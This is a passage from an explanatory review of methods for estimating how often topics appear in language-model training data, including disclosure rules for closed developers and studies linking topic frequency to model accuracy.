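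But the correction works only if the researcher knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the researcher believes it is 99.9%, but it is really 99.89%, a difference of one hundredth of a percentage point. The classifier finds about 1,190 documents, and the formula gives 211, roughly double the true number. If the specificity is really 99.91%, the classifier finds about 990 documents and the formula gives −11, which is impossible.

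To measure specificity that precisely, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 100,000 off-topic documents, according to the usual formula for sampling error.

Checking a sample of the documents that the classifier labelled as on-topic is much easier. If people read 500 of the 1,090, they should find about 41 that are truly on-topic. That suggests about 90 among the 1,090, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100, with a standard error of about 15. The researcher still has to know the sensitivity, which requires a set of on-topic documents that someone found without the classifier.

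Hojel and colleagues made such a set for mathematics by choosing 42 web addresses whose pages were almost all mathematical. Their model labelled 97.6% of these pages as mathematics, although pages from dedicated sites are probably easier to recognise than a typical page. In a sample of 102.6 million documents, it labelled 0.52% as mathematics. If it never mislabelled other documents as mathematics, the true share would be about 0.53%. If it mislabelled 0.2% of them (a specificity of 99.8%), the true share would be only 0.33%. This uncertainty would hardly affect whether users are told that a subject as broad as mathematics is "common" or "rare", but it could change what they are told about a single disease.

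### Data density

Data density measures how much training text is close in meaning to a question, so it does not need a list of names or categories. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, calculated it using an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that are close together. For a question with vector q and n training texts with vectors x₁ to xₙ,

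density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K_h(xᵢ, q), summed over all n training texts.

K_h is the kernel, a function that gives more weight to closer texts. One kernel that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used is the Gaussian, whose value at distance d is exp(−d²/2h²), leaving out a constant factor. The researcher chooses h, the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance and so, in effect, how broad the topic is. When h is 0.5, the weight is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 0.5, and 0.14 at distance 1. When h is 0.1, the weight at distance 0.5 is only about 0.000004, so only near-copies count.

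The researchers first tested whether adding text similar to a question to the training data raises both the question's density and the model's accuracy on it. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 other questions, mixed with different numbers of paraphrases of each test question and, in some runs, an exact copy. Adding paraphrases raised both density and accuracy on the test questions, and adding exact copies raised them further. Density predicted accuracy even though it was calculated without the correct answers or the model's output.

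However, a paraphrased test question is much closer to the original than an ordinary web page on the same subject is. The researchers also removed one broad subject at a time from the fine-tuning data, which is more like a difference in topic coverage. Density fell as expected, but accuracy changed slightly and inconsistently, and removing mathematics questions even seemed to affect the model's results in biology. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

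Kirchenbauer and colleagues next applied the method to pretraining data, using the Pile with duplicates removed and a model trained on it, Pythia 6.9B. They cut the corpus into 3.5 billion overlapping pieces of 50 words. Adding up all the distances for every question would take too long, so they used the 1,000 nearest pieces and a random sample of 10,000 others, weighting each group by its share of the corpus. The nearest pieces had almost no effect on the total, because they were only 1,000 out of 3.5 billion. The random sample gave a weak trend in the wrong direction, in which higher density went with slightly worse predictions. They suggest that a text close to many random texts is "close to nothing in particular". They got more sensible results from the nearest pieces alone.

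These tests measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On passages from the training corpus, perplexity fell clearly as the density of the nearest pieces rose. On MMLU questions, density had no significant relationship with perplexity, although the perplexity of the correct answers fell slightly as density rose. On a third set of questions, OpenOrca, density was related to the perplexity of the questions but not of the answers. The results on answers matter more for a display, but they were weaker. A lower perplexity for the correct answer also does not mean that the model will give that answer.

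The paper's summary says density explains "a significant fraction of the variance" in perplexity, but the reported results are regression coefficients and p-values, which don't show how large that fraction is. With 10,000 texts, a simple correlation of 0.04 would have a p-value below 0.001 but explain only 0.16% of the variance. The introduction calls the effect small. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also discuss a less encouraging study by Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), which found that the many similarity measures it tested could not explain performance across benchmarks.

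Density is still attractive for a display because it reflects the whole question, including details such as the symptoms in Jadair's Lyme disease example. But text that is close in meaning to a question may not help answer it. A question about Lyme disease may be close to text about other tick-borne infections, and a false statement about the cause of the disease may be close to a true one. Density also has no natural unit, so users would need to see the density of other questions for comparison.

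Storage would be another obstacle. The embedding model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for the Pile produces 384 numbers per text, so 3.5 billion vectors take up about 5 TB at four bytes per number. Splitting OLMo 3's corpus in the same way would produce roughly 140 billion vectors, which would take up more than 200 TB uncompressed, about four times the size of the corpus's infini-gram index.

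### Choosing a method

For a question about a named person or place, an entity count is the most practical starting point and is easy for users to understand. Subject labels are better for describing a whole corpus. Density is the only one of these methods that uses the full wording of a question, but the evidence that it predicts good answers from pretraining data is weak.

| Method | What it counts | Cost in the studies | Finest topic |
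|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking (Kandpal and colleagues) | Documents that mention an entity, or two entities together | Three weeks on 128 cores for 2.1 TB | One named entity, or a pair |
| Alias lists (Mozafari and colleagues) | Mentions of an entity's unambiguous names | Seven days on 16 machines to index 27 TB, plus alias checks by GPT-4.1 | One named entity |
| Subject labels (Hojel and colleagues) | Documents in a fixed category | About 90,000 GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents | A three-digit subject code, such as algebra |
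| Data density (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | Training text close in meaning to a question, weighted by distance | Vectors for 3.5 billion pieces of text, plus a search for each question | One question, depending on the bandwidth |

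## Estimating frequency when the training data is secret

All of these methods need the training corpus, and the companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep theirs secret. Such a company could count topics in its corpus and show the frequencies in its product. Anyone else has to rely on what the company discloses, or estimate the frequencies from the model or public sources.

### What developers disclose

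Users could not learn how often a topic appears in the training data from the disclosures that current rules require. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what goes in it. For text, the developer chooses one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two corpora in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of almost 10,000. The developer must also name each large public dataset, defined as one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind (such as text or images) used in training. For content the developer scraped itself, the summary lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped, although smaller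 companies can list fewer.

The Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their sources, partly to protect trade secrets. If a summary listed a medical journal's website, readers would know that the developer had scraped a lot from it, but not how much of that text was about Lyme disease.

The summary must give the month when the developer last collected data and state whether the model continues to train on newer data. If it does not, users can tell which events are too recent for the corpus to cover, which helps them estimate frequency.

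Few developers had published a summary by early 2026. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for older ones. In a search that ended in January 2026, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Later that month, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

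Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. But a summary can get a high grade without revealing much about the content of the training data. Bria AI's summary got an A for usefulness, although it describes a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail.

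The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is a similar law. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers twelve items, such as the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they include personal information. Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges, and the law does not require a breakdown by subject.

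OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems together. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content. It states that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and still does, without giving a cut-off date for any particular model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can publish far more than most do. The index does not estimate how often topics appear in training data.

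### Estimating frequency from the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the weights contain clues to how often a name appeared in training (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*).

Their method works on facts that link a subject to an object through a relation. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the object is the trumpet, and the relation is the instrument that a musician plays. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", each layer of the network updates a vector for each token. Let s be the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the vector at the last token of the final layer, from which the model produces "trumpet". The calculation that leads from s to o is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close:

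o ≈ Ws + b.

Here W is a matrix, a grid of numbers that multiplies the vector, and b is a fixed vector. Both are the same for every musician.

To find W, the researchers calculated how much each number in o would change if a number in s changed slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. They found b by averaging the amounts they had to add to make the formula exact for each example. They also rescaled W for each relation, because the averaged changes tend to be too small.

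This is like approximating a curve with a straight line that touches it at one point. Suppose s and o were single numbers and the model calculated o = s². At s = 3 the slope is 6, and the line is o ≈ 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61. At s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. A relation has a good linear map when one such formula works for nearly all of its subjects.

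Merullo and colleagues measured the formula's quality in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the formula gives the same answer as the full model. Causality is the share of cases in which someone can use the formula to change the model's answer. For example, they ran the formula backwards to work out how to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that it led to "guitar", then let the model continue from the edited vector and checked whether its answer changed. They relied mostly on causality because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost every question, and a formula that always gave that answer would look faithful.

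They compared these scores with the number of times each subject and object appeared together in training. The comparison covered 24 relations and three models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish enough information to reconstruct the training data in order, so the researchers could count appearances up to each of eight checkpoints. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they used counts from the whole Pile.

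Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the object's. Relations above a certain average number of joint appearances had an average causality of more than 0.9, which the researchers consider almost perfectly linear.

| Model | Training corpus | Joint appearances needed, on average |
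|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | The Pile | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | About 4,000 |

The threshold was the same early and late in training. Larger models may need fewer appearances, but Merullo and colleagues note that they cannot conclude this from three models.

These thresholds are averages for a whole relation, so they are a poor guide to an individual fact. The map from countries to capitals could be very good because web pages often mention France and Japan, even if they rarely mention a few small countries. A model can also answer correctly without a good map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, although the causality for that relation was only 44% and the stars and constellations had appeared together 21 times on average.

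To estimate the count for one name, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the quality scores for the linear map, the language model's accuracy, and the probability the language model gave to the correct answer. They tested the forest on relations left out of its training data, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

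About 70% of its predictions for objects were correct by this standard. Without the linear-map scores, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower. The average error on a natural log scale was 2.1 with those scores and 4.2 without them, or factors of about 8 and 67. Even with the scores, a name with an estimated 1,000 mentions might easily have 120 or 8,200. That may be accurate enough to tell a famous name from an obscure one, but not to classify a name near the boundary between "common" and "rare".

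The researchers then treated one language model's training data as if it were secret. They trained the random forest on another model, applied it to the first, and adjusted for the difference in total training tokens.

| Share of predictions within a factor of ten | Linear-map scores | Probability and accuracy only | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts, OLMo to GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
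| Object counts, GPT-J to OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pair counts, OLMo to GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pair counts, GPT-J to OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method clearly helped with object counts for GPT-J. In the other direction, its advantage was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. The figures for pairs look higher because most pairs had similar counts, so guessing the average already worked well. The method adds little for pairs, which matters because Kandpal and colleagues found pairs more informative than single entities for rare facts.

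Some individual errors were enormous. These are estimates of how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data, made by a random forest trained on OLMo:

| Subject in the prompt | Object | Estimate | True count | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 5 |
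| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 |

The estimate for Princess Diana was 44 times higher with William in the prompt than with Harry, though it should not depend on which son is mentioned. The error for Boötes would be worse in a display, because users would see a fairly obscure constellation labelled as a very common subject.

Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions about secret data from this method without other evidence. They do not guarantee that it works beyond the settings they tested. They also could not show that frequency causes the linear maps to form, because that would require retraining the models on altered data. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of the outside of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42.

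The method would be hard to use in a display even if it were more accurate. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most of the leading chatbots. It also needs the correct answer and several other examples of the same relation, so it suits a question about who sings in a band better than one about whether a rash needs treatment.

### Asking the model what is well known

A much simpler option is to ask the model how popular a subject is, which works even when the weights are secret. Mozafari and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3, which let them compare the model's answers with counts from its training corpus. They used 2,000 entities, split equally among people, places, organisations, works of art and products.

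They asked in two ways. In the direct method, the model scored each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three scores. In the pairwise method, the model chose the more popular of two entities. The researchers asked three times, took the majority answer and combined all the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each entity a positive strength and assumes that

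P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If A has a strength of 8 and B has a strength of 2, A should win 80% of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, then sorts the entities by strength. It can use indirect evidence, because an entity that beats frequent winners must be strong.

The results below are Spearman correlations for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The table also includes Wikipedia page views, which do not depend on the model.

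| Correlation with corpus count | All entities | Rarest group | Most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise ranking | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, did worse overall, with 0.614 for direct scores and 0.737 for the pairwise ranking.

The correlations for all entities are higher than they would be for a random sample. Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities of each type at random, but kept only the 200 with the lowest corpus counts and the 200 with the highest. Suppose a ranking puts every entity in the correct half but orders each half at random. Its expected correlation is

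1 − (200² − 1) / (400² − 1) ≈ 0.75.

A ranking could therefore reach 0.75 just by separating very rare entities from very common ones. The pairwise ranking scored slightly higher, and page views scored about the same. Neither score shows how well these methods would rank the 92% of entities in between, which probably include many that a display would have to label.

The correlations within the rarest group are low partly because all its members have low counts, so small differences are hard to detect and a few missed mentions can change the order. As a rough illustration, if the logarithm of the corpus count and the model's judgment followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.67 across all 5,000 entities would shrink to about 0.31 among the rarest 4%. So the pairwise ranking may be a reasonable guide over the full range, even though it is poor at ordering rare entities.

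The same calculation for the most common group turns 0.509 into about 0.85 for the full range, which suggests that the model's judgments really are worse for rare entities. Their quality also varies a lot by entity type. Among the rarest entities, the pairwise correlation was 0.48 for products but only 0.14 for people.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the model's judgments follow its training data more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. However, every correlation they report is with the corpus count. To support their conclusion, they would also need to compare the model's judgments with Wikipedia page views.

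Popularity also differs from frequency. Millions of people may know a song that few have written about. A model may also mistake an obscure person for a famous namesake, as entity linkers do.

The pairwise method took about 4.8 million prompts. A display could avoid most of these by having the model compare each new subject with a few dozen reference entities. For a closed model, the true counts of the reference entities would still be unknown, so the display could only give a rough position, such as "better known than most towns", instead of a number of mentions.

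### Page views, search results and substitute corpora

Wikipedia page views are a free proxy for frequency and can be used for any model. Mozafari and colleagues counted views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the corpus ends. Stopping there keeps later news from making an entity look more common than it was in the training data. They give Greenland as an example of a subject that may have become more popular since.

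But among the rarest entities, page views had almost no correlation with how often each one appeared (0.003 for people and −0.022 for places), possibly because page views measure how much people read about a subject, while a corpus contains what people or programs have written. A small village may appear on thousands of automatically generated weather and property pages that hardly anyone visits. Many specialist subjects have no Wikipedia page.

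A search engine's result count is available for subjects that Wikipedia leaves out. However, it is usually only an estimate, and it reflects the web today, so it can include pages published after the developer collected the corpus. It can also include pages that the developer filtered out. Like any other string count, it is less reliable for ambiguous names.

Counting in an open corpus gives more control, since the person searching can read the matches and combine different names for the topic. Open and secret corpora probably share a lot of material from Common Crawl. Their sizes may be very different, so shares are more useful to compare than counts. For example, 280 mentions in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens is 200 per trillion. A secret corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 2,000 mentions if the share were the same.

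That last assumption may be wrong. Wettig and colleagues showed that a filter for educational pages can more than double the share of health content. Such a difference hardly matters when one subject has ten mentions and another has a million. Private data is a bigger problem. OpenAI's disclosure lists data from partners, users and human trainers, as well as synthetic data, and an open corpus may contain none of it. If a company had licensed a medical publisher's archive, counts from the open corpus could greatly underestimate how often a rare disease appears in the model's training data.

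The EU summaries name the large public datasets used to train a model, though they contain no topic counts. A researcher could search those datasets instead of guessing which open corpus is most similar to the training data. The resulting count would be a minimum for those sources if the developer used all of each dataset.

For a closed chatbot, an open corpus is probably the best of these substitutes, because its counts have a clear meaning and a person can inspect the text behind them. A researcher could test this substitute by estimating the counts in an open model's training corpus from a different open corpus, then comparing the estimates with the true counts. Until someone has measured the error in such estimates, a display should show which corpus its counts come from.

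### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest test measures the probability the model gives to the text, since models tend to predict text better after training on it. But they also predict simple or formulaic text well when they have never seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore used only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. In a passage of 100 tokens, for example, their test might average the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely. An unseen passage should contain some tokens with very low probabilities, and training on a passage raises the probabilities of such tokens.

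Tests of this kind have worked poorly on pretraining data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues applied several to the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Most barely did better than guessing. A model often trains on a text only once or a few times, which leaves little trace, and unseen texts share many phrases with texts in the corpus. Duan and colleagues also showed that some earlier results looked better because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so a test could succeed by detecting the date of a text.

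Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs much more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text makes. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen text outside it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The method stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings, on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

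A test that is unreliable for one document could still help estimate how much material on a topic was in the training data if someone applied it to many documents. Suppose a researcher collects web pages about Lyme disease and runs a test that correctly identifies 65% of seen pages and 65% of unseen ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.7 allows. If the test labels 40% of the pages as seen, the earlier formula for classifier error estimates that (0.40 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.65 − 1), or about 17%, were actually seen. But if the test correctly identifies 60% of unseen pages, the estimate falls to 0%, and if it identifies 70%, the estimate rises to 29%. To measure those rates, the researcher needs to know whether some pages were in the training data, and that information is missing when the data is secret.

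Even a perfect test of whether a model was trained on a given page would not give the topic's frequency. It could show that the model was trained on 90% of the pages the researcher collected, but not how many other pages on the topic were in the corpus. If a web-trained model was trained on nearly every public page about a rare disease, the share will be high even though few pages in the corpus discuss the disease.

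Name-cloze tests use a model's answers to find out which books it knows. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Speak, Memory*. They removed a character's name from a short passage that contained no other names and asked the model to fill it in. The passage usually contains few clues to the name, so a high score over many passages suggests that the model has memorised parts of the book. OpenAI's models did better on books whose passages appeared more often on the web.

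That relationship makes the test harder to interpret, because a model could have learned a famous line from quotations without training on the book itself. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) compared 12,916 books, some of them in Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers have used for training. Models filled in names more accurately for books in the collection, and the difference was larger for less popular books. This suggests that the test can detect access to the full text as well as fame.

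A researcher could give the test to every available novel set in a particular country, or adapt it to history books about that country. High scores would be good evidence that those books appeared repeatedly in the training data. Low scores would be hard to interpret, because a model may not be able to restore any names from a book it was trained on only once. For a rare subject, scores would probably be low whether or not the books were in the training data.

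## How a model's accuracy changes with frequency

To test whether a topic's frequency predicts accuracy, researchers ask a model many questions, group the questions by how often the relevant terms or facts appear in the training data, and compare the share of right answers in each group. The best-known early studies appeared in 2022 and 2023 and mostly used open models, because only those came with a corpus in which researchers could count terms and facts.

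### Arithmetic

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues started with arithmetic, where a number's frequency should not affect the accuracy of a model that has learned the rules. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile and tested three models trained on that dataset with questions such as "What is 23 times 18?". The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They calculated a performance gap, which is the accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth. They also calculated this gap for pairs of numbers, based on how often the two appear within five words of each other.

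These results are for GPT-J, the largest of the three models, with two worked examples in the prompt. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Average accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by frequency of both numbers together | Gap by frequency of the first number and the answer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

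Even the rare numbers in this test appeared millions of times in the Pile. A person mentioned a million times would be famous, so a display could not use the same boundary between "common" and "rare" for every kind of question.

Part of the gap in multiplication probably arises because the most common numbers below 100 are likely to be small or round ones, such as 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 23 and multiplying by 24. The effect of frequency also depended on how simple the rule was. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it was almost always right after eight examples, and frequency made very little difference.

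### Facts about people and places

Kandpal and colleagues used their counts of documents that mention both halves of a fact to study how accurately models answer trivia questions. They tested the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

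If the rise was steady, accuracy increased by about 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. Going from 10 documents to 100 would help as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a display should probably use a logarithmic scale. BLOOM still got many of the well-covered questions wrong, so its users should not have assumed it was reliable on common topics.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measures popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents. The researchers built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects in Wikidata, because existing question sets concentrated on famous subjects. They tested ten models, including two versions of GPT-3. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was about 0.4 for the newer version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model.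 A correlation of 0.4 is a clear trend over thousands of questions, but it leaves most of the variation between individual answers unexplained.

The effect of popularity also depended on the type of question. Models often named the right country for an obscure subject, possibly because they could guess it from the subject's name, and popularity had little effect on those questions. Popularity mattered more for questions about who wrote a book or directed a film, which are hard to guess. A display that uses only the subject's count would show the same warning for both kinds of question.

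### Model size and training time

Larger models know more facts, but in PopQA most of the improvement was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly, and the newer, much larger GPT-3 answered only 19%. Giving a model relevant text helped more than making it larger. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved Wikipedia passage in its prompt did better on these questions than GPT-3.

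Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose slowly with model size, in almost a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending the line suggested that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, about 5,700 times as many as the largest BLOOM model. This extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes they tested and assumes that nothing else about training changes, so it is a poor forecast for later models.

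The *Pythia* researchers repeated the arithmetic and trivia tests on checkpoints saved during training to see when the effect of frequency appears. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show a correlation between frequency and accuracy after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training. The correlation was mostly absent in smaller models, which seldom gave right answers even about common facts. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common and rarest numbers widened as training continued.

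Frequency seems to predict accuracy best when a model has learned the common facts but not yet the rare ones. If a model gets everything wrong or everything right, its accuracy doesn't vary with frequency. Since this relationship changes with model size and training, a developer would have to measure it again for each new model.

### Correlation and cause

Rare subjects can also be hard for other reasons, which makes it difficult to tell whether rarity itself causes errors. Badhe and colleagues point out that a tokenizer usually splits rare names into more pieces than common words. They also cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt gave the relevant symptoms. There is little training text about rare diseases, but they are also difficult for doctors to diagnose, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

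Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as an explanation by measuring how accurately people answered the Natural Questions items. Five people had labelled each question, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, they could read the necessary text, and finding an answer on a page is different from remembering it. The researchers suggest that people found the rare questions easier partly because the Wikipedia pages were shorter.

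A better test is to change the training data and see whether accuracy changes. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions with many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

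This is good evidence that models learn these answers from the relevant documents. But the researchers deleted all of a question's documents at once, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall if they had deleted only half. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell so much more for common facts.

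Kirchenbauer and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, described earlier, came closer to testing different amounts of text, but they added paraphrases of the test questions instead of ordinary web text.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the frequencies themselves. They trained small models (163 million parameters) to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in the corpus they drew on and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that simply picks the country mentioned more often will wrongly choose France.

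Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. They then tended to pick the country in a particular position in the question, and finally most of them learned to compare the areas, if enough of the training text contained such comparisons. When the researchers changed the training mixture so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for frequently seen countries almost disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner.

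This shows that the distribution of mentions can change a model's answers. Even late in training, models trained on the natural distribution were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared in every test. They did not alter the training data of those larger models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small ones.

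### The vocabulary of a whole test

Frequency may also matter for more than individual facts. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, used the popularity of words to quantify how pretraining affects performance. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the vocabulary of a corpus matches that of a test, using the formula

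cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w), summed over all words w in the test.

Q(w) is the word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the corpus. Suppose a test contained only two words, used equally often, and each made up one in 1,024 words of the corpus. The cross-entropy would be 10 bits. If each made up one in 512, it would be 9 bits. A cross-entropy one bit lower therefore means that the test's words are, on average, twice as common in the corpus.

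Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four corpora. When they compared three of the corpora on eight tests, those with lower cross-entropy always gave higher accuracy. But the corpora also differ in quality and style. To reduce these differences, the researchers ranked the documents within one corpus, DCLM, by how much each helped match the vocabulary of seven tests. They then trained each model on 70 billion tokens from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or from all of them.

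Accuracy on the seven tests rose at every step towards a smaller, better-matched selection, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the selection improved the models on the targeted material without making them better in general. Documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share some of its subject matter, so the result supports measuring topic coverage, but it cannot show that repeating particular words would be enough. Most of the tests were also multiple-choice, so a model only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others.

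### Frequency in different languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the infini-gram team) tested whether the pattern holds outside English in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the documents in Dolma, the model's training corpus, that contain both the subject and the object in that language.

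The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of a right answer was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, 0.95 after 125 billion, and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion. This timing roughly agrees with *Pythia*, where 65,000 steps amount to about 136 billion tokens.

The correlation of 0.93 can't be compared directly with the 0.4 for PopQA, because it uses the share of right answers in groups of facts, and averaging over a group removes most of the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers in English. Their best rule, which predicted a right answer whenever a fact had at least 108 documents, was correct for 82% of facts. Always predicting a right answer would have done almost as well, because OLMo got about 80% of the English facts right.

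Frequency affected accuracy within each language. In Russian, for example, OLMo was almost always right about facts with more than 1,000 documents. But it also got many rare facts right in languages that use the Latin alphabet. In Catalan, where the best cut-off was 2,506 documents, it correctly answered 384 questions about facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to English text about the same facts. This transfer was limited and mainly helped with relations involving names, which different languages often spell alike.

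A display for Catalan speakers would therefore need to count English text as well as Catalan text. Some string counts already mix languages by accident. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a count of either word includes documents in both languages. The Arabic and Chinese names don't match the English spelling, so a fact could look rare in those languages even though the model had processed thousands of English documents about it. Whether to warn the user would depend on how well the model can use the English text, which varies by language and type of fact.

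### Closed models

Outsiders cannot count how often a topic appears in the training data of the largest closed models, so they can test these models only with proxies for frequency. This was already true of GPT-3, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated its training-data counts by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a small public corpus. They put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses page views for all ten models, including those with public training data. The curves based on real counts come from open models, most of which are small by current standards.

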